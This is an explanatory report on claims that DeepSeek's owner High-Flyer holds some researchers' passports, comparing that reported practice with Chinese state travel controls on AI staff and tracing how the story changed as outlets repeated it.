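# Reports that DeepSeek holds its employees' passports

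## DeepSeek, its owner, and the ways a Chinese employee can be kept from travelling

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company, reportedly stops some of its researchers from travelling abroad freely, and its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, reportedly keeps their passports. The claim first appeared in March 2025 in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (2025), a report by the US technology publication The Information, and other outlets soon repeated it. It is unclear whether the company's managers imposed the reported restrictions on their own initiative, on orders from the Chinese state, or in response to hints about what officials would like.

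### The company and its owner

Liang Wenfeng studied engineering at Zhejiang University and made his money in quantitative trading, which uses computer models to choose investments. He co-founded the trading firm High-Flyer in the mid-2010s and bought thousands of AI chips while running it. In July 2023 he spun off its AI research as DeepSeek, with himself as chief executive. Both firms are headquartered in Zhejiang, a wealthy coastal province south of Shanghai.

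DeepSeek became famous within a week. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, a "reasoning" model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and let anyone download it for free. By 27 January its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. That day shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell by about a sixth. Three weeks later Liang attended a meeting that Xi Jinping held with the heads of private companies in the Great Hall of the People in Beijing.

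The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, published shortly after the first report, put DeepSeek's staff at about 130, with roughly 200 more at High-Flyer. (By late 2026 DeepSeek had close to 400 employees.) A rule for "some" of the research staff would therefore have affected a few dozen people, perhaps a hundred. Few of them could have described it to a reporter without their managers guessing who had talked.

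According to The Information, company executives forbade the travel, while the outlets that repeated the story name High-Flyer as the holder of the passports. The difference matters little, because DeepSeek and High-Flyer count as one employer for most purposes. Liang founded both firms, and DeepSeek closed its first big round of outside investment only in May 2026.

### Five ways to lose a trip

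Press accounts often conflate several different kinds of control. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, for instance, described the surrender of passports to employers as "an exit ban applied informally and without judicial review". An exit ban is an order by a Chinese authority that border officers carry out. When an employer holds an employee's passport, a different person makes the decision and the evidence left behind is different, though the effect on the traveller may well be the same.

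Suppose a DeepSeek engineer is invited to present a paper at a conference in Vancouver. She has a valid passport and a Canadian visa, and she wants to go.

**Advice not to travel.** An official phones her or her manager and suggests that this is a bad time to visit North America. Nobody at the airport would stop her, but the advice works because she worries that ignoring it could hurt her career or the company's standing with the authorities. The Wall Street Journal reported in early March 2025 that officials had given this kind of advice to leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers. According to The Decoder's summary, officials worried that travellers might leak sensitive information, American companies might buy valuable technology, and a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

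Advice not to travel leaves almost no evidence. If the engineer declines the invitation because of it, the organisers in Vancouver get the same polite email they would have got had she been busy. Liang turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* mentioned this right beside the official advice, but Liang avoids publicity and could have had other reasons. Reports of such advice tend to be anecdotal. In August 2026, howardschinaexplainer, a blogger on Chinese affairs, wrote in *China's New Border Controls and the End of the Reform-Era Bargain* of friends and relatives who had been "persuaded" to cancel visits to Europe or Britain.

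Under a **reporting requirement**, the engineer must tell the authorities her dates for Vancouver, but she needs nobody's permission to go. The authorities can enforce the rule only by penalising people who fail to report, and it leaves a form or a message in somebody's files. *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg story syndicated in The Edge Singapore, reports that some private-sector AI engineers had been under such a rule "for some time" before anything stricter arrived. Her report also lets officials know whom to telephone. If one then advised her not to go, the trip could end without anyone having refused it, even though reporting looks harmless next to the other controls.

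Under an **approval requirement**, an engineer who hears nothing from the authorities has to stay, whereas under a reporting requirement she can go. Bloomberg's May 2026 story was about a change from reporting to approval. It said that government agencies had begun telling selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they needed permission before going abroad. An approval requirement leaves more evidence, because there is an application and an answer (or a telling lack of one), and at least two parties know about it.

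Bloomberg did not describe what would happen to someone who went to the airport without permission. Border officers could enforce the rule with a list of names, or the employer could keep the passport until the trip is approved. Chinese state bodies have long used the second method. *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* (Nye and Sun, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, examines internal documents from a ministry, a provincial department and a university. Registered staff hand their passports to the personnel department, along with their permits for Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. They then apply for each trip separately, and must apply again to change an itinerary. Passport holding and approval are parts of the same system there, which is one reason people who know it might assume that a held passport means an official is involved.

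A company can hold an employee's passport without any government restriction on her travel. Suppose an engineer gave hers to the personnel office months ago, either willingly or because refusing seemed unwise, and her manager now refuses to return it. She is not on any government list, and a border officer would let her through if she had it. Her employer can stop her from leaving because it has the document and because disputing the matter could have consequences for her. The evidence would be inside the company, in a receipt, a line in a register or an email from personnel. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster citing The Information, reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key employees so that they could not leave the country "without approval". It did not specify whose approval was needed, which would help show whether the restriction came from the company or the government.

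An **exit ban** can stop a DeepSeek engineer at passport control even if she has her passport and the company has paid for her flight. Only an authority can impose one. According to Nye and Sun, fourteen Chinese laws provided for exit bans by 2023, and the State Council, China's cabinet, has since added further grounds. Under its rules in force since September 2026, one ground is a breach of export-control or technology-transfer rules that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

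Of the five controls, an exit ban should leave the most evidence. *Open Doors, Tighter Controls*, an analysis of the September rules from the Japanese research institute GRICI, explains that authorities generally give the person written notice with the reasons, the legal basis and the means of appeal. They may withhold advance notice where national security is at stake, and the traveller may then find out only at the airport. Even then, people tend to talk about being stopped at the border. In June 2026, howardschinaexplainer recounts, officers in Shenzhen stopped the wife and son of the human-rights lawyer Yu Wensheng on their way to Hong Kong and reportedly told them that their leaving could "endanger national security". Nye and Sun searched the official database of court judgments and found that mentions of exit bans roughly doubled each year between 2021 and 2024, though most court-ordered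 bans come out of civil disputes unrelated to engineers. The best-known case in the AI industry is that of two co-founders of Manus, a Chinese-born AI firm that had moved to Singapore, whom authorities barred from leaving China while officials reviewed the firm's sale to Meta.

The engineer's trip to Vancouver to give her talk can be blocked in two separate ways. High-Flyer can hold her passport without any official order, or the authorities can stop her at the border even if DeepSeek's managers support the trip. In a mixed case, an official asks the company to hold her passport. This case causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence, because the engineer sees only the company's actions even though the state made the decision.

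### Three explanations

**Company policy** means that the firm acted on its own, most likely to stop rivals from hiring its researchers or learning its trade secrets. **State direction** means that it acted on an official instruction. **Informal guidance** means that officials expressed concerns without giving an order, and managers chose to hold passports in response. The engineer's situation when she asks for her passport is the same under all three, but they should differ in other ways.

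| What one might find out | Company policy | State direction | Informal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make an exception for Vancouver | Her manager | Only the authority | Her manager, perhaps after sounding out an official |
| What happens if she resigns | She gets the passport back and can fly | The restriction follows her to the next job | She gets the passport back, and advice may follow her |
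| What other AI firms do | Each does as it sees fit | Much the same, from about the same time | They share the aim and differ in method |
| What is on paper | Company records only | An order, a notice or a list of names | Company records only |

Very little of the information needed to fill in the table is public. The wording of the first report is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the travel rule was company policy. The Information's three sources on the rule said executives forbade the trips, but staff would also hear an official instruction from executives, who may have good reason not to mention where it came from.

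However, two other sources told The Information for the same report that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. Officials who screen investors might also want a say in which engineers travel abroad, which makes both state direction and informal guidance more plausible. But the screening doesn't show that officials gave instructions about employees, and the two claims come from different sources.

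Bloomberg's 2026 reporting fits state direction better than anything from 2025 does. According to the version in The Edge Singapore, the authorities were choosing people for their importance to the country and not simply for their rank or employer, which suggests that the restriction would still apply after a change of job. But that story came fourteen months after the first one, and it describes employees at private firms needing permission to travel. It mentions only state-owned enterprises as holding employees' passports. The state may have taken over a practice that the company began, created a separate one, or formalized what it had been quietly requesting all along.

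Informal guidance is the hardest of the three explanations to test, because nearly any fact is consistent with it. The Next Web came close to proposing it when it wrote that firms' passport rules appear "sometimes" as corporate policy and "sometimes" as government guidance, but it cited no specific source. The timing also fits, since the Wall Street Journal's story about official advice appeared about two weeks before The Information's story about DeepSeek. But DeepSeek also had its own reasons to act in those weeks, because it had just become world-famous and competitors would want to hire its small staff.

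A written order would count against informal guidance from officials. So would proof that High-Flyer was already keeping passports before R1, when officials had much less reason to care about the company. That second possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because a quantitative fund depends on secret trading models, and High-Flyer had those to protect long before it had a famous chatbot.

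### The main reports and rules by date

- **1 March 2025:** The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States; the date is The Asia Business Daily's.
- **Mid-March 2025:** The Information reported the travel restrictions at DeepSeek, and by 17 March Singh (2025), in *DeepSeek's "National Treasure" Status Leads to Travel Restrictions for Top Engineers*, was retelling the story.
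- **24 March 2026:** The Financial Times reported the exit bans on the two Manus co-founders.
- **April 2026:** The State Council issued two regulations, on supply chains and on foreign sanctions, that list exit bans among the available measures.
- **26 May 2026:** Bloomberg reported the approval requirement for AI staff at private firms, in a story also published as Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).
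- **1 June 2026:** Beijing published investment rules that also restrict sending technical staff abroad, as noted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.
- **15 September 2026:** The State Council's new exit and entry rules took effect, an event that the news agency AFP covered in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).
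- **28 September 2026:** Bloomberg reported that some spouses and children now needed approval as well, according to a Taiwanese account of the story by 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*.

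## What The Information reported in March 2025

The Information published its article on DeepSeek at 6:51 a.m. Pacific time on Friday 14 March 2025, late evening in Beijing. Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu wrote it. Osawa works in Hong Kong and used to cover Chinese technology companies for The Wall Street Journal. Liu had written ten days earlier about DeepSeek's effect on China's black market for Nvidia gaming chips. Only the first two paragraphs of the 14 March article are free to read, and they do not mention passports.

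### What executives did and what the province did

Osawa and Liu write that sudden fame had given DeepSeek a status "akin to national treasure" and that restrictions on the company were one result. Citing three people "familiar with the company", they report that in recent weeks executives had forbidden some of the staff who research and develop AI models to travel abroad freely. They cite two other people for the second restriction, investor screening.

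The Information attributes the travel rule to managers but the screening to the Zhejiang government. It probably left officials out of the travel claim deliberately, because the next sentence names the provincial government, and an official order keeping engineers in the country would have been the bigger story. Most likely none of the three sources mentioned such an order, or none was sure enough for The Information to print it. This doesn't mean the sources ruled one out.

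The reporters themselves connect the two restrictions in their remark about fame and its consequences. Their headline describes DeepSeek as "being closely guarded" without identifying who is guarding it.

The word "freely" in the travel claim is also ambiguous. It may mean that employees can travel with a manager's approval, or it may be a polite way of describing a complete ban. The phrase "in recent weeks" is clearer and suggests that the rule began in roughly February or early March 2025, after R1 had made the company famous. That timing is some evidence against the idea that High-Flyer was only continuing an old practice from its trading business. But the phrase applies only to the travel rule, and the firm could have collected passports earlier.

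### The investor screening

DeepSeek had many potential investors to screen. The Information had reported in February that the company was considering outside money, and GZERO Media, a US world-politics outlet, listed Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that had tried to invest. Liang was reportedly hesitant. The day before Osawa and Liu's article, the Financial Times reported that he was putting research ahead of revenue and that DeepSeek's revenue the previous month had covered its running costs for the first time. A blogger, dipakraj9801 (2025), relayed both points along with a Reuters summary of the travel story.

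The officials' screening may not have bothered the company much, because Liang was turning investors away himself. He may have asked officials to screen them, or he may have had no say in it.

DeepSeek had not always been so close to the provincial authorities. On 13 February Wang Hao, the Communist Party secretary of Zhejiang, hosted a technology policy symposium with local firms including Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree, but DeepSeek did not attend. *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025), by Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, argued that officials had surely invited the company and that it had probably declined. If this guess was right, DeepSeek was still able to refuse the most powerful official in the province a month before the province was reportedly vetting its visitors.

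Screening of this kind also needs regular contact, because someone has to tell the officials who wants a meeting and the officials have to answer. So by mid-March the officials probably had an easy way to raise other subjects with DeepSeek's managers, including foreign travel, without putting anything in writing.

In April 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek was trying to raise money at a valuation above $10 billion. Five days later it reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest at a valuation above $20 billion. It is unclear whether Zhejiang officials screened either company first.

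### The passports

The public learned the passport details from other outlets, some of which had evidently seen the full article. The Verge, a US technology site, ran a two-sentence item, which Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) attributes to Kylie Robison, a senior AI reporter at The Verge. The text in The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports* says DeepSeek "has taken the passports of some key employees". Quoting The Information, Robison writes that the aim was to stop leaks of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". She mentions three anonymous sources, presumably the three people behind the travel claim.

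*Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*, from the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, has almost the same quotation, but with "commercial" instead of "trade" secrets, perhaps because it was translated. Unless ForkLog took the line from The Verge, this is a second sign that the phrase was in the original article.

TechCrunch, another US technology site, named a different holder of the passports. DigiBangla Tech's *China's Tightened Tactics on AI* (2025), which summarises TechCrunch's 15 March story, says that High-Flyer had kept some employees' passports and so limited their travel. Firstpost and The Asia Business Daily also name High-Flyer. The versions do not really conflict, since DeepSeek and High-Flyer are in effect one employer. None of them makes clear whether an engineer could have refused.

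The number of people who handed over a passport is less clear. According to the free text of The Information's article, the travel rule applied to "some" of the research and development staff. The Decoder wrote that employees working on AI models must surrender their passports, which sounds like all of them, but the summary in an earlier copy of the same article mentions only "some of its developers". A later Decoder article reduced this to "a few prominent" employees without citing anything new. The Decoder's first article said the number was unclear and put DeepSeek's staff at about 130, which provides little more than an upper limit. The reports are consistent with anything from a handful of people to most of the research team.

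The later Decoder article was about a US think tank's study of 201 DeepSeek researchers. That is more than the company's whole staff in March 2025, probably because the study included people who were named on DeepSeek's papers but worked elsewhere. Forty-nine of the researchers had experience in the United States, and 15 of the 201 were working at US institutions at the time of the analysis. Nobody has reported how managers chose whose passports to hold, but if they were worried about foreign job offers, people with American contacts would have been the obvious ones to keep in China.

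The phrase about secrets is the most useful detail from the paid part of the article. Companies protect trade secrets for their own benefit, but state secrets concern the government, and Chinese law can restrict travel by people with access to them. However, "could constitute" is an odd way to describe information that the authorities have already classified. It sounds more like managers worrying that something an engineer says abroad might later count as a leak of state secrets. They could have come to that worry themselves or heard it from an official. The wording is therefore slight evidence against state direction, at least through a formal secrecy designation, but it doesn't show whether the company set the policy on its own or followed informal official guidance. It is also unclear whether the words came from a source or from the reporters.

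The Decoder wrote twice in its short article that it was unclear whether DeepSeek's management or the Chinese authorities had imposed the restrictions. Its writer knew about the passports, and so had read either The Information's full article or a good account of it. If Osawa and Liu had described an official order later in their article, The Decoder would hardly have called the question open.

### The headhunters

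In May 2026, Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reported that headhunters had been warned to stay away from DeepSeek's staff. It mentioned this alongside the investor screening and Bloomberg's report of the approval requirement, so readers might assume the claim came from one of those reports. The free part of The Information's article doesn't mention headhunters, nor do the March 2025 accounts in The Decoder, Firstpost and DigiBangla Tech. The claim may come from the paid part of the article or from another report.

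The source of the warnings would be worth tracing. If they came from High-Flyer's lawyers, this was ordinary commercial behaviour and fits a company trying to keep its researchers. A call from a provincial official would mean that the government was taking an interest in DeepSeek's employees as well as its investors, which the two sources on the screening did not say.

### What three insiders could know

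Someone "familiar with the company" could be an engineer, a manager, a former employee, an investor or a friend of any of them, and these people would know very different things.

An engineer who has handed over her passport knows who took it and what reason they gave her, but she would not normally know whether an official had phoned the chief executive the week before. If three engineers heard the rule at the same staff meeting, all three can confirm the rule, but they count as only one source for the reason behind it because they are repeating the same manager.

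A senior manager might know about a call from an official or have seen a written instruction. But a manager would take a greater risk by talking to a foreign publication, and would have good reason to leave the government out of the account. A former employee or an investor would probably have heard the story second-hand.

The published wording fits sources who saw the effect of a decision better than sources who saw an order. In it, executives forbid travel for a stated purpose, and none of the outlets that passed on the paywalled part mentions a document, a government department or an official's name. This is what one would expect if there was no order, or if there was one and the staff never saw it. The three sources are therefore good evidence that DeepSeek restricted travel and, assuming all three spoke about the passports, that somebody at the two firms was holding them, but they are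 poor evidence about who wanted this done.

The Information's later record on DeepSeek gives some idea of how good its contacts are. Its April 2026 report that the company was raising outside money proved right within weeks. It was less accurate about the release of V4, the successor to DeepSeek's V3 model. In January 2026 it cited two people with direct knowledge of the plan as saying that V4 would arrive "in the coming weeks", and in early April it still expected the model within a few weeks. But launch plans can slip, so a source can describe one accurately and still turn out wrong. People are unlikely to be wrong in that way about whether they still have their own passports.

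### Whether anyone else confirmed it

No other outlet appears to have confirmed through its own sources that DeepSeek holds employees' passports. The Verge, Firstpost, NDTV and ForkLog all credit The Information. According to DigiBangla Tech's summary, TechCrunch does too, and had asked DeepSeek for comment. The "insiders" in The Decoder's article appear to be the same three people. dipakraj9801's account of the Reuters report mentions the travel restriction and the investor screening but not the passports. The headlines of The Information's later DeepSeek stories, at least up to late April 2026, do not mention the passports either.

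The lack of confirmation from other outlets should lower one's confidence in the passport claim only a little. Other reporters did have sources who knew about DeepSeek, and the Financial Times cited two of them on the company's finances that same week. But newspapers rarely put much work into confirming a rival's scoop unless they can add something new, and an employee whose passport is held by the company has good reason not to talk to a journalist.

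Bloomberg had its own sources for its May 2026 story, but they described the need for official approval before a trip. *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, a Reuters item in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, repeated Bloomberg's report, noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it, and did not mention passports. Bloomberg's account makes it more believable that DeepSeek's researchers cannot travel freely, but it does not help establish whether High-Flyer holds their documents. The Next Web mentioned the surrendered passports in its article on Bloomberg's story, so they can look like one of Bloomberg's findings, but it presented them as an earlier case from the weeks after R1's release.

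*China Locks Down AI Talent* (2026), a post on the blog AI Tool Briefing for companies that buy AI software, says Bloomberg traced the practice to December 2025, when High-Flyer supposedly began holding the passports of some DeepSeek executives. Such a report from Bloomberg would be the missing confirmation, but the version of its story in The Edge Singapore mentions passport holding only at state-owned enterprises. Elsewhere in the same post, the blog credits the December date to greatandhra, an Indian news site. The date is also nine months too late, since The Information had reported the travel restrictions in March. High-Flyer could have collected a second batch of passports in December, this time from executives, but the blog's attribution is too muddled to be good evidence of that.

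## Reports of travel controls imposed by the Chinese authorities

Two weeks before The Information's article appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. The Financial Times and Bloomberg reported stricter controls in 2026. In these reports, officials restrict travel, whereas The Information's sources described a decision by DeepSeek's executives. None of the reports is about the passports at DeepSeek, so using them to explain why the company would hold passports requires inference.

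### Advice to avoid the United States

The Journal published its story on Friday 28 February 2025, US time, though some outlets date it to 1 March. The story relied on people "familiar with the matter". According to Timsina's (2025) summary for Reuters, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the Journal reported that officials were discouraging executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, from visiting the United States and its allies unless they absolutely had to.

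It is hard to tell how firm this advice was. Timsina first wrote that the authorities were "instructing" people, then that they were discouraging them. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* uses "instruct" in the headline and "recommend" further down, while GZERO Media (2025) called the advice a warning. Both the Asia Business Daily and GZERO Media add that there was no outright ban, but an executive who travelled to the US anyway might well have disobeyed an official.

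The officials' fear of leaks could apply to any well-informed engineer, but their fear that a foreign government would detain an executive mostly concerns prominent people, and few at DeepSeek apart from Liang were prominent. The Journal compared the risk of detention with the case of Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei vice-chairwoman whom Canada arrested in 2018 at Washington's request. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* also mentions a worry that skilled people would settle abroad. Holding a researcher's passport would help prevent leaks and emigration, but it would not stop American companies from buying or licensing Chinese technology, which also worried officials.

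The advice came with a requirement that executives who decided to travel tell the authorities their plans before leaving and explain on their return what they had done and whom they had met. Having to account for every meeting probably discouraged some trips by itself. The reporting requirement that Bloomberg described in 2026, which had applied to some engineers "for some time", therefore already existed for executives by early 2025.

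Liang's refusal of the Paris invitation fits the advice, since France is an American ally, but the Journal's sources apparently did not give his reason. They said another founder of a major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 because of instructions from Beijing. Officials were therefore already interested in at least one AI founder's travel before DeepSeek released R1 and became famous. This slightly weakens the assumption that any restriction imposed before R1's release was the company's own idea.

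According to the Asia Business Daily's summary, officials gave the advice in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. It is unclear which agencies the officials worked for, how many people they spoke to, and whether any of those people worked at DeepSeek. The advice may have reached only founders and senior managers. If so, ordinary researchers would have heard their employer's version of it.

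### The two founders of Manus

The clearest case of a state-ordered travel control involves Manus, a startup that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Manus started in Beijing and announced in July 2025 that it had moved its office to Singapore. That December, Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus for $2 billion and would close the startup's operations in China. According to Fortune (2026), the Chinese authorities quickly said they would review the deal, because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

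On 17 March 2026 The New York Times reported that Manus's managers might face exit restrictions. About a week later the Financial Times reported that two of them did. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing, where officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules. According to OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*, which closely follows the newspaper's text, two of the three people said that after the meeting the authorities told Xiao and Ji not to leave China during the review. The two men, who were based in Singapore, could still travel within China.

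The authorities had not opened a formal investigation or charged anyone. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*, severe punishment was unlikely even if the authorities found a breach, and they were looking for a way to intervene in the sale. The authorities can evidently impose an exit ban very early in a dispute and use it as pressure in a negotiation.

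The Financial Times had no more sources for the ban than The Information had for DeepSeek's travel rule, but it is clearer who was behind the restriction in the Manus case because the employer and the state had opposing interests. Meta maintained that the purchase was legal and had begun building Manus's software into its own products, so it had no reason to want the company's two leaders stuck in China. But DeepSeek's managers and Chinese officials could both gain from keeping DeepSeek's researchers in the country, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of which of them decided on it.

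The government did not confirm the ban, even though published reports had given names and identified an agency and a meeting. According to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), a reporter from the news agency AFP asked about the ban at the foreign ministry's briefing on 26 March, and the spokesperson, Lin Jian, said he was unaware of the matter.

Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By early September Manus was operating independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji may now leave China. The authorities had tied the ban to the review, so a ban that outlasted the review would look more like a way of keeping valuable people in the country.

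The case is a poor model for what happened at DeepSeek in early 2025. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely bars people who may face an investigation from leaving the country, but nobody has suggested that DeepSeek's researchers were suspected of anything at that time. If the authorities had been worried about one researcher, they could have barred that person directly. Barring several dozen researchers who had done nothing wrong would have been more awkward, and it would have been easier to ask DeepSeek to keep their passports.

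### Approval for selected AI staff

Bloomberg's story of 26 May 2026 was the first of these reports to say that DeepSeek's own staff needed state approval to travel. The sources were again "people familiar with the matter", and Bloomberg did not say how many there were.

ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which reproduces Bloomberg's text, cites sources who described officials adding people to a list one at a time. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, so the list could include a young researcher with rare skills but not that researcher's manager. Two engineers in DeepSeek's office could therefore be under different rules.

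Bloomberg could not establish how many people the requirement covered, how senior they had to be, or which jobs officials might add. It named DeepSeek only as an example of the firms affected, so the list might include one DeepSeek employee or most of the research team. Bloomberg did not identify the agencies either. Its reporters asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment, perhaps because they thought it was involved or only because it oversees the industry. The ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply.

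China had for years restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. Bloomberg found the extension to private companies unusual. Much of China's best AI talent emerged after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly at large technology companies and private start-ups. Controls that worked through state employers would not have covered most of them.

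Bloomberg noted that the requirement could make it harder for companies to recruit and keep staff, and that engineers who want an international career may decide to leave China while they are still too junior for the list. DeepSeek would run the same risk if it held passports on its own initiative. It had just become the most admired AI firm in China and could perhaps tolerate putting off a few applicants, but the risk is still a reason to doubt that its managers would take such a step lightly.

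Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's story, but that should not count for much against it. The copy of the Reuters item on Asian Media Group's site credits a reporter in Barcelona, and news agencies commonly add such a note when they relay a rival's story before finding their own sources. Still, the approval requirement, like the passport claim, rested at first on one outlet's reporting.

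Bloomberg's sources said that the new requirement was not necessarily linked to Meta's purchase of Manus, although Beijing had demanded only weeks earlier that the purchase be reversed. If they were right, officials may have been working towards an approval requirement before Meta's offer, perhaps starting closer to the events at DeepSeek in 2025 than the report's date suggests.

### Spouses and children

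On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies whose work officials regard as vital to state security. These relatives need approval even for a short trip. The Business Times carried the story in Singapore as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

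Internetua, a Ukrainian technology site that quotes the story at length, attributes to two sources the claim that government departments had already told several specialists that their families' trips needed approval. Officials also planned to add more people to the list over time. According to 黃, Bloomberg stressed that the rule was not a blanket ban on leaving, and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone on the list.

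Another Taiwanese article, 吳 (2026), *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, followed on 1 October. It had no new sources but gave examples of the trips affected, such as holidays, visits to relatives and short business journeys. The article also relays speculation that the real aim is to stop whole families from fleeing together. It doesn't name anyone who holds this view, but an engineer whose husband and daughter are still in Hangzhou has a strong reason to come home from a conference. 吳 adds that the older controls on sensitive state jobs had sometimes covered relatives as well. Officials may have been applying a familiar practice to private companies.

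The extension of the travel controls to relatives is stronger evidence of state control than anything in the May story. High-Flyer can ask an engineer for her passport because she wants to keep her job, but it has no comparable power over her husband, so a rule covering relatives almost certainly comes from the authorities. The rule also suggests that the 2026 system does not depend on employers keeping documents, at least for relatives.

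It is unclear whether any DeepSeek employee's family is affected. 黃 mentions the company only as one of those whose staff had come under the approval requirement earlier in the year. Separately, Internetua relays a Gizmodo report of 23 September that China's internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and another AI company, Moonshot, had passed their users' queries to Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. Such an inquiry could lead to exit bans like those the Manus founders received. If a DeepSeek executive is reported to be unable to leave China, the reason may therefore be unrelated to keeping talent in the country.

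### Whether these controls explain the passports

The approval requirement came too late to be the original reason for holding the passports. Bloomberg reported it fourteen months after The Information's article, though it had probably been in force for a while by then. The Business Times dates the restrictions on private-sector staff to "earlier in 2026", and Internetua to the beginning of that year. Even if they started on 1 January, High-Flyer had reportedly already been holding passports for more than nine months.

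Bloomberg's sources described the approval requirement as something that agencies had just begun, which counts somewhat against state direction in 2025. If they had known that DeepSeek's researchers had been under a state order since early 2025, they would have had good reason to mention it, because the policy would then have been an old one that was spreading. But the sources may not have known DeepSeek's history, and the requirement may be older than the reports of it. Bloomberg wrote that, for engineers who had to report their trips, there "hasn't necessarily been a requirement to obtain approval", so perhaps a few people did need approval earlier. DeepSeek, as the most famous AI company in the country, would have been an obvious place to try the rule out.

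The early 2025 advice is a better candidate, because it came before The Information's article and officials gave it in DeepSeek's province. But it differs from the passport holding in several ways.

| | Official advice, early 2025 | Passport holding at DeepSeek, early 2025 | Approval requirement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips affected | To the United States and its allies | Any trip that needs a passport | Any foreign trip |
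| People affected | Leading entrepreneurs, researchers and executives | Some key employees | People on an official list, and some of their relatives |
| Who applies it | Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang | High-Flyer, according to most accounts | Government agencies that Bloomberg did not name |
| Whether the person can still go | Yes, after reporting the trip | Only if the company returns the passport | Yes, with approval |

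High-Flyer's reported practice, whether or not it was a response to the advice, was much stricter than what officials had asked for. An engineer without a passport cannot take a holiday in Thailand, for example, and the Journal's sources described no official objection to such trips.

DeepSeek might have had ordinary reasons to collect the passports. Suppose an official tells Liang that his senior people should avoid America and must report any trip they do make. Liang now has to know about each trip in advance, and he may expect the blame if a researcher flies to California without telling anyone. If the personnel office keeps the passports, nobody can leave the country without asking. The official never mentioned passports, and the engineers hear only that the company wants them. Informal guidance of this kind would fit both the Journal's report and The Information's.

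The story about Liang is a conjecture, and the behaviour of other companies is some evidence against it. Alibaba also has its headquarters in Zhejiang, and the same advice could have reached many more firms in Beijing and Shanghai. If the advice alone were enough to make managers collect passports, several companies should have done so in early 2025, but the summaries of the Journal's report do not mention any that did. DeepSeek may have been under more pressure than the others after R1, or the others may have collected passports without reporters finding out. Still, something particular to DeepSeek seems to have mattered, and its managers' own fear of losing researchers is an obvious possibility.

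One founder cancelled a trip in 2024, which suggests that officials had been giving such advice for some months before DeepSeek's executives restricted travel in early 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in between, and its success could have led officials in Zhejiang to repeat their advice to the company more forcefully in the same few weeks that its managers had their own reasons to act. The closeness of the two reports in time is therefore only weak evidence that one caused the other. It would help to know when High-Flyer first asked an employee for a passport, and whether an official had spoken to Liang about travel before then.

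## How the claim changed as it was repeated

Most people who have heard about the DeepSeek passports read a rewrite of another outlet's story. In some versions, the Chinese government took the passports, or someone forced High-Flyer to keep them. Others move the events to December 2025. Any of these details would help determine whether this was company policy or state direction if it came from someone who knew, but they all seem to have originated in the rewriting.

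### March 2025: the executives drop out

The Information reported that DeepSeek's executives had restricted travel. A day later, on 15 March, DigiBangla Tech's summary of TechCrunch's article described the company as under "stringent government regulations". Firstpost and NDTV used similar phrases, so all three probably got the idea from TechCrunch. The description was a reasonable summary of the whole story, because the Zhejiang government was reportedly screening investors. But other writers then applied it to the travel restrictions, which The Information had attributed to executives.

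| Outlet | Date | What it says | What its source says |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Asia Business Daily | About 22 March 2025 | The Chinese government confiscated the passports | Executives restricted travel, and High-Flyer kept the passports |
| ForkLog | March 2025 | High-Flyer "has been compelled" to store the documents | No other account of The Information's article mentions compulsion |
| NDTV | March 2025 | Xi Jinping's administration labelled DeepSeek a "national treasure" | Fame had earned DeepSeek a status "akin to national treasure" |
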